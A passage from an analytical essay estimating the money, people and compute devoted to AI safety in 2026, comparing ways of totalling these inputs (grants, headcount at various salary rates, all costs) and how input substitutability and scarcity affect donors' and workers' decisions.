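| Cobb-Douglas | +41% | +41% | +100% |
| CES with σ = 0.5 | +33% | +33% | +100% |
| Fixed proportions | 0% | 0% | +100% |

In 2017, effective altruism leaders expected gains of 36% from twice the funding and 48% from twice as many good applicants. These add up to 84%, almost the same as the 83% that a Cobb-Douglas function would give. But this comparison assumes that doubling both would have doubled the good they did, and without an estimate of that combined gain, the two answers can't show how well money and people substitute for each other. If doubling both would have added only 84%, the same answers would make them look like nearly perfect substitutes.

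### How far this applies to safety research

Safety research varies much more in its need for compute than the work in these studies does. In mathematical theory, compute has almost no weight, so σ hardly matters. Interpretability research on frontier models is closer to Whitfill and Wu's frontier experiments, but the match is imperfect because many safety studies only run an existing model, which takes far less compute than training one of similar size.

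AI companies also choose their mix of inputs under different conditions from safety nonprofits. The companies can buy chips by the thousand and use their own models freely. A nonprofit with a small budget, donated chip time and no access to model weights uses the inputs it can get, which may not be the most productive mix. Applying the companies' σ to safety research is therefore a guess, and 2.58 is the riskiest value to borrow because it would lead an analyst to assume that plentiful compute can make up for missing researchers.

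Each input's share of spending matters, as well as σ. Suppose a field divides its budget sensibly, with 90% for people and 10% for compute. The amount of compute then changes, while prices and the number of people stay the same.

| Rule | Compute quadruples | Compute falls by three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | +30% | −7.5% |
| Cobb-Douglas | +15% | −13% |
| CES with σ = 0.5 | +8% | −23% |
| Fixed proportions | 0% | −75% |

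The sum is too high by at most 30% when a small input grows, which is minor compared with the other uncertainties in a resource total. The error can be much larger when a small input shrinks. The total would fall by only 7.5% while the field lost up to three-quarters of its output. The same error can occur with inputs that cost little but are hard to replace, such as grantmakers' time.

### Is a rough total good enough?

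One reply to the objection is that ranking the world's problems requires only a rough total. A tenfold error changes a score on 80,000 Hours' scale by only 2 points, and the organisation would regard two problems 2 points apart as close.

We can test this with a field that has a balanced mix of two inputs, each worth the same in dollars, and a sum scaled to equal output. If only one input then increases, it has to grow about 400-fold under Cobb-Douglas before the sum is ten times output. The figure is 38-fold with σ = 0.5 and 19-fold with fixed proportions. Few fields are likely to be so unbalanced in things that money can buy, so the reply is good for comparing problems. It fails when an essential input is missing altogether, as when every study in some area needs a model that researchers there can't use.

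The reply doesn't help people who have already chosen AI safety and want to know what to contribute. In the example where compute quadrupled, the sum overstated output under fixed proportions by a factor of only 2.5. That error is well within a factor of ten, even though more compute was worth nothing and more labour was worth a great deal.

### Rebalancing over time

Another reply is that shortages are temporary. Davidson notes that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, and cites a hypothesis by the economist Chad Jones to explain why. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce without adding machines will use the new workers badly at first, but it can later reorganise around them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) makes the related point that AI research projects with vast amounts of labour can move to questions that need less compute.

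Safety researchers who can't get chips can work on theory or policy instead, so the field as a whole can replace compute with labour more easily than any one project can. The substitute work may be less valuable, though, especially if they were studying a problem that appears only in large models.

The main weakness of this reply is that a resource total covers one year, and hiring may take longer. The field with fixed proportions needed 150 more units of labour to make full use of its new compute. If it can hire only 50 in the first year, and sells 200 units of compute to pay for them, its output rises by 50%, to 150, while the sum has risen by 150%.

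Some adjustments are much faster than others. A funder can rent chips within days if providers have them available, but finding and training a good employee can take over a year. Money alone may never buy access to an unreleased model. The reply is therefore convincing for compute and for junior staff over several years, but weak for experienced people and access in any single year.

### Reporting the scarcest input

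The remaining option is to keep the sum and name the scarcest input beside it. In the fixed-proportions example, the entry would read "2,000 units; labour is scarce". A donor would then know not to give compute, which she couldn't learn from the sum alone. This takes almost no extra work and corrects the most harmful error.

Naming one shortage for the whole field would mislead some groups when they lack different things. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers, while some of the organisations it might fund were short of money. A theory group may need people while an interpretability team needs chips. The analyst should therefore say which groups each shortage applies to.

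A label also doesn't show how severe a shortage is. It would be more useful to report how much output would rise if the field doubled each input alone, and what each doubling would cost. With 100 units of labour and 1,600 of compute in fixed proportions of 4 units of compute to 1 of labour, doubling labour would double output, and doubling compute would add nothing. Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling either would add 41%, so neither is scarce enough to block progress. But if a unit of labour still costs as much as 4 units of compute, doubling labour costs as much as 400 units of compute and doubling compute costs 1,600, so doubling labour gives the same gain for a quarter of the cost.

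## A worked total for AI safety in 2026

Donors expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, and roughly 1,500 people work on it full-time. An analyst could turn these figures into a total anywhere from $149 million to $2.4 billion, depending on the convention used.

### Counting the money

The $1.85 billion is the sum of 13 rows on Manifund's list, and the same rows add up to $566 million for 2025. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding are on track to exceed $1 billion, not counting its biosecurity grants. The whole billion therefore seems to belong in a total for AI safety. The same work received $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million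 in August 2026 alone.

A grant commitment can cover several years of spending. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical research group, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI. These total $138 million, but the recipients will spend only about $58 million of it in a year. If every grant in this portfolio lasted two years, and grantees spent half the money in the year of the award, they would spend $676 million in 2026, which is half of the 2025 commitments plus half of the 2026 ones. Manifund's list would then total $1.53 billion. Actual grant lengths vary, so the calculations below start from commitments and treat the two-year case as a variation.

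Several other rows are targets or estimates. For the five least certain, Manifund also gives information that supports a lower amount.

| Funder | Expected for 2026 | Lower figure | Basis of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | $130 million | AI grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | $60 million | Its giving in 2025 |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | $30 million | Its giving in 2025 |
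| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | $60 million | Amount it had mobilised by August |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | $25 million | Estimate in Trace, Manifund's grant database |

Using the lower figures would cut the list by $385 million, to $1.47 billion.

Double counting matters much less. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that expects to give $11 million, gets much of its own money from Coefficient Giving. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $2 million to Lightcone Commons, which is also on the list. These overlaps come to about $16 million at most. Dustin Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and about $5 million for Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient Giving's billion includes that money too, the overlap rises to about $50 million, less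 than 3% of the list's total.

Some of the money also goes to other causes. About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), so its row for that year is about $5 million too high.

Earlier totals were much smaller, partly because they left out some of the money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put 2024 funding at $111 million, including $64 million from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving now puts its own 2024 funding at $168 million, although that figure may cover a wider range of work.

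Trace has recorded a total of $3.5 billion in AI safety funding, with dated grants going back to 2007. That is less than twice the amount expected for 2026, so the choice between a yearly and a cumulative total matters less than it would in a field that had grown slowly.

### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It estimates that about 600 FTEs do technical work and 500 do other work, such as policy and advocacy, compared with an estimated 400 in total in 2022. McAleese listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess for each.

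McAleese's total is probably too low. A commenter noticed that the new version had raised the estimates for past years, and thought McAleese might be finding people only some time after they start working on AI safety. A similar delay now could mean that the true number is 50% to 100% higher, or 1,650 to 2,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the change came from a simpler model in which every organisation has always been its present size. That helps explain the higher numbers for the past but doesn't show that the list is complete. The AI Security Institute received applications to the Alignment Project from 466 institutions, about four times as many as the 119 organisations in McAleese's data. Not all of them were already working on AI safety, but some probably were.

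The number of people also depends on how the field is defined. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand" focus on the most important challenges from AI, a broader group of problems that includes the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power.

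AI companies are the largest known gap in McAleese's count. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI focus on making AI safe. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 25. Mentat notes that Olson's count doesn't define safety work, so she may have included people whom McAleese would leave out, such as staff who deal with everyday misuse.

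McAleese also lists only 15 people at Coefficient Giving, while Manifund's figures for all 13 funders add up to 140. We can update his total by replacing these two groups:

| Step | FTEs |
|---|---|
| McAleese's 2025 total | 1,100 |
| Remove his figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | −105 |
| Remove his figure for Coefficient Giving | −15 |
| Add Olson's figure for four AI companies | +373 |
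| Add Manifund's figures for 13 funders | +140 |
| Total, rounded | 1,490 |

Everyone else in this total is from the 2025 count, so it misses most of the hiring that the new money has paid for.

### Four conventions

An analyst can count only grants, count only people and multiply by a cost per person, add up every cost once, or report the inputs separately. The cost per person could be the $100,000 in 80,000 Hours' scoring table, or a higher figure based on a real salary. Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences, a research foundation, is offering fellows $160,000 a year, with AI alignment among its priorities. Adding benefits at the American average and $50,000 for overhead brings the total to about $280,000.

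The scores below use the formula behind the same scoring table, in which a tenfold larger total lowers the score by 2 points.

| Convention | Calculation | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants alone, 2025 | Sum of Manifund's rows | $566 million | 4.5 |
| People alone, 2025 | 1,100 × $100,000 | $110 million | 5.9 |
| People alone, 2025 | 1,100 × $280,000 | $308 million | 5.0 |
| Grants alone, 2026 | Sum of Manifund's rows | $1.85 billion | 3.5 |
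| People alone, 2026 | 1,490 × $100,000 | $149 million | 5.7 |
| People alone, 2026 | 1,490 × $280,000 | $417 million | 4.8 |
| All costs once, 2026 | Itemised below | $2.41 billion | 3.2 |
| Separate figures, 2026 | No sum | None | None |

80,000 Hours' own rule takes the lower of the scores for money and staff, so it would give AI safety 4.5 for 2025 and 3.5 for 2026.

Counting all costs once means starting with the grants and adding only what they don't pay for, so most nonprofit researchers add nothing.

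| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Sum of Manifund's rows | $1,852 million |
| Likely overlaps | Three cases described above | −$16 million |
| Smaller funders | $7 million + $5 million | $12 million |
| Funders' own staff | 140 × $280,000 | $39 million |
| Safety staff at AI companies | 373 × $1.28 million | $477 million |
| Government staff | 136 × $280,000 | $38 million |
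| Donated compute from Nvidia | 80 days at $50 million a year | $11 million |
| Safety compute at AI companies | Undisclosed | – |
| Total | | $2,413 million |

The smaller funders are the Future of Life Institute, which made $7 million in grants in 2025, and the company Mercor, which has promised $5 million. For company staff, the total uses Anthropic's average compensation, which is only a rough guide but is closer to what these companies pay than $280,000.

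The government staff counts come from McAleese, who lists 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office, 10 at the American testing body CAISI and 1 at the British research agency ARIA. Multiplying these counts by a staff cost leaves out what these bodies spend on compute and grants. The total also omits the £27 million Alignment Project, because some of its money comes from funders on Manifund's list and grantees may spend it over several years. Including all of it would raise the total by about 1.5%.

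Nvidia has committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to research in the UK on the safety and security of AI agents. It announced this on 13 October, so at most about 80 days' worth, or $11 million, belongs in 2026. That figure is still too high if Nvidia used list prices or if researchers haven't started using the chips.

The total also leaves out some researchers whom universities pay from their own funds. McAleese's technical list has about 130 people in university groups. Even if none of them had philanthropic grants, including them would add only $36 million.

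Reporting the inputs separately avoids choosing a rate for people at all.

| Input | Figure for 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic money | $1.85 billion | Commitments and targets, not spending |
| People | 1,490 FTEs | Mostly 2025 data, with many people missing |
| Donated compute | $250 million over five years from Nvidia | Number of chip-hours and method of valuation unknown |
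| Safety compute at AI companies | Undisclosed | Could exceed all the grants |
| Work by AI agents | Undisclosed for safety research | Estimates of uplift cover other kinds of work |
| Model access | A dated list of permissions | Companies and governments can change it at short notice |
| Attention | A dated note on polls, votes and bills | May concern other aspects of AI |

Coefficient Giving, which is still short of staff itself, says AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them.

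### Why money and people give different scores

For 2025, the grants total is five times the total from counting each person as $100,000. Under logarithmic returns, an analyst who counted only people would therefore value the next dollar five times as highly as one who counted only grants.

Part of the reason is that the two counts cover different groups. Of McAleese's 1,100 people, 110 worked at AI companies and 136 at the four government bodies, and the funders on Manifund's list don't normally pay their salaries. Some people in university groups also had other funding. So at least 22% of the headcount has no matching money on the list.

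This should make the total for people larger than the total for money, but it is much smaller. If the other 854 people cost $280,000 each, they would account for $239 million, or 42% of the grants. The remaining $327 million went on compute and other large expenses, on work in later years, and on people whom McAleese didn't count. Many of the grants go to individuals who don't appear on any organisation's team page. BlueDot has made 1,276 grants, almost all in 2026 and mostly for a few thousand dollars.

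The gap widened in 2026, when the grants came to 12 times the value of people's work, counted at $100,000 per person. Some of the widening is real, because Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to plan for more compute and higher salaries. The rest comes from comparing this year's money with a headcount mostly from last year, and nobody can tell how much is real without a new count.

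### Which assumptions matter most

The table starts from the total of $2.41 billion and changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the value of the next dollar as a percentage of its value at $2.41 billion, assuming logarithmic returns. The largest changes come first.

| Changed assumption | Total | Score | Next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour: 1% of Anthropic's compute budget runs agents, and each chip does one person's work | $29.3 billion | 1.1 | 8% |
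| Attention: everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast counts as an active supporter | $19.4 billion | 1.4 | 12% |
| Lab spending: three companies each spend $2 billion on safety compute | $8.4 billion | 2.2 | 29% |
| Lab spending: only Anthropic does | $4.4 billion | 2.7 | 55% |
| AI labour: agents make people 2.5 times as productive | $3.0 billion | 3.0 | 79% |
| Staff rate: $100,000 for everyone | $1.9 billion | 3.4 | 125% |
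| Staff rate: AI companies' pay doubles | $2.9 billion | 3.1 | 83% |
| Grants: lower figures for the five uncertain funders | $2.0 billion | 3.4 | 119% |
| Grants: Coefficient Giving's last two years | $2.1 billion | 3.4 | 116% |
| Attention: 1% of those worried about AI's speed are active supporters | $2.6 billion | 3.2 | 93% |

The largest figure for AI labour relies on a future scenario from 80,000 Hours, in which a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human knowledge worker. About $400 million a year, or one percent of Anthropic's compute spending, would pay for 200 million chip-hours, equal to 96,000 years of full-time work. At $280,000 a year, that work would be worth $27 billion, but only the $400 million of compute belongs in the total. The more realistic row uses an uplift of 2.5, the upper end of the range for late 2026, and adds the equivalent of 2,235 people.

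The high figure for attention is just as doubtful, because it treats an answer to a pollster as $100 worth of work. The number of supporters could also change within weeks. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention within days of Jacob Coxon's post. Political donations are easier to measure and much smaller. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) calls AI safety PACs a major funding force in the midterms, but the $35 million identified earlier for Public First would raise the total by only 1.5%.

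Apart from those two cases, lab spending is by far the most important unknown. The $2 billion in the table is 5% of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its third-quarter rate, and it would exceed all the grants on Manifund's list. The row for three companies assumes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spend the same amount. The real share could be well under 1%, and lab spending would then hardly change the total. A published figure from each company would therefore improve the estimate more than a perfect list of grants.

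The staff rate has a modest effect on this total because it applies only to people the grants don't pay. If the total counted only people, raising the rate from $100,000 to $280,000 each would make it 2.8 times as large. An analyst who counts only people should work mostly on the rate and the headcount, while one who counts all costs should ask the companies about compute.

### Which decisions depend on the convention

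A donor choosing between two AI safety nonprofits doesn't need any of these totals. Both belong to the same field, so the total affects them equally, and the choice depends on what each would do with the money.

The convention also seldom matters for a rough ranking of problems. The highest and lowest scores for 2026 are 5.7 and 3.2, and 80,000 Hours regards even a 3-point gap as a close call. But the analyst has to use the same convention for every problem. Counting only people for AI safety but all spending for another problem could make AI safety look 16 times as neglected as it would with all its costs counted.

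A donor who wants to know what the next dollar is worth will get similar estimates from counting only grants and from counting every cost once. The estimate is 30% higher with grants alone, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about lab compute. Counting people at $100,000 each would make the dollar look 12 to 16 times as valuable, which could easily change how much she gives.

The choice of measure matters more for deciding when to give. The next dollar lost 69% of its value between 2025 and 2026 if effort is measured by grants, but only 26% if it is measured by headcount. Even the 26% drop occurs largely because the later count includes company staff and grantmakers whom McAleese missed. A donor who relied on the headcount would see little reason to hurry. Coefficient Giving argues for giving early because organisations need time to hire and expand before a possible wave of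 new donations arrives.

How a person's time is valued can reverse the choice between working in the field and donating. Suppose a software engineer could either join a safety nonprofit or give it $500,000 a year. If a year of her work counts as $280,000, the donation adds more to the total. But under the square-root rule, a 1% increase in people is worth as much as a 1% increase in money, so one more person is worth the $1.85 billion divided by 1,490, or about $1.24 million. She should then take the job, provided she is as good as the average person already in the field. Even if the field has 3,000 people, her year would be worth $617,000, still more than the donation.
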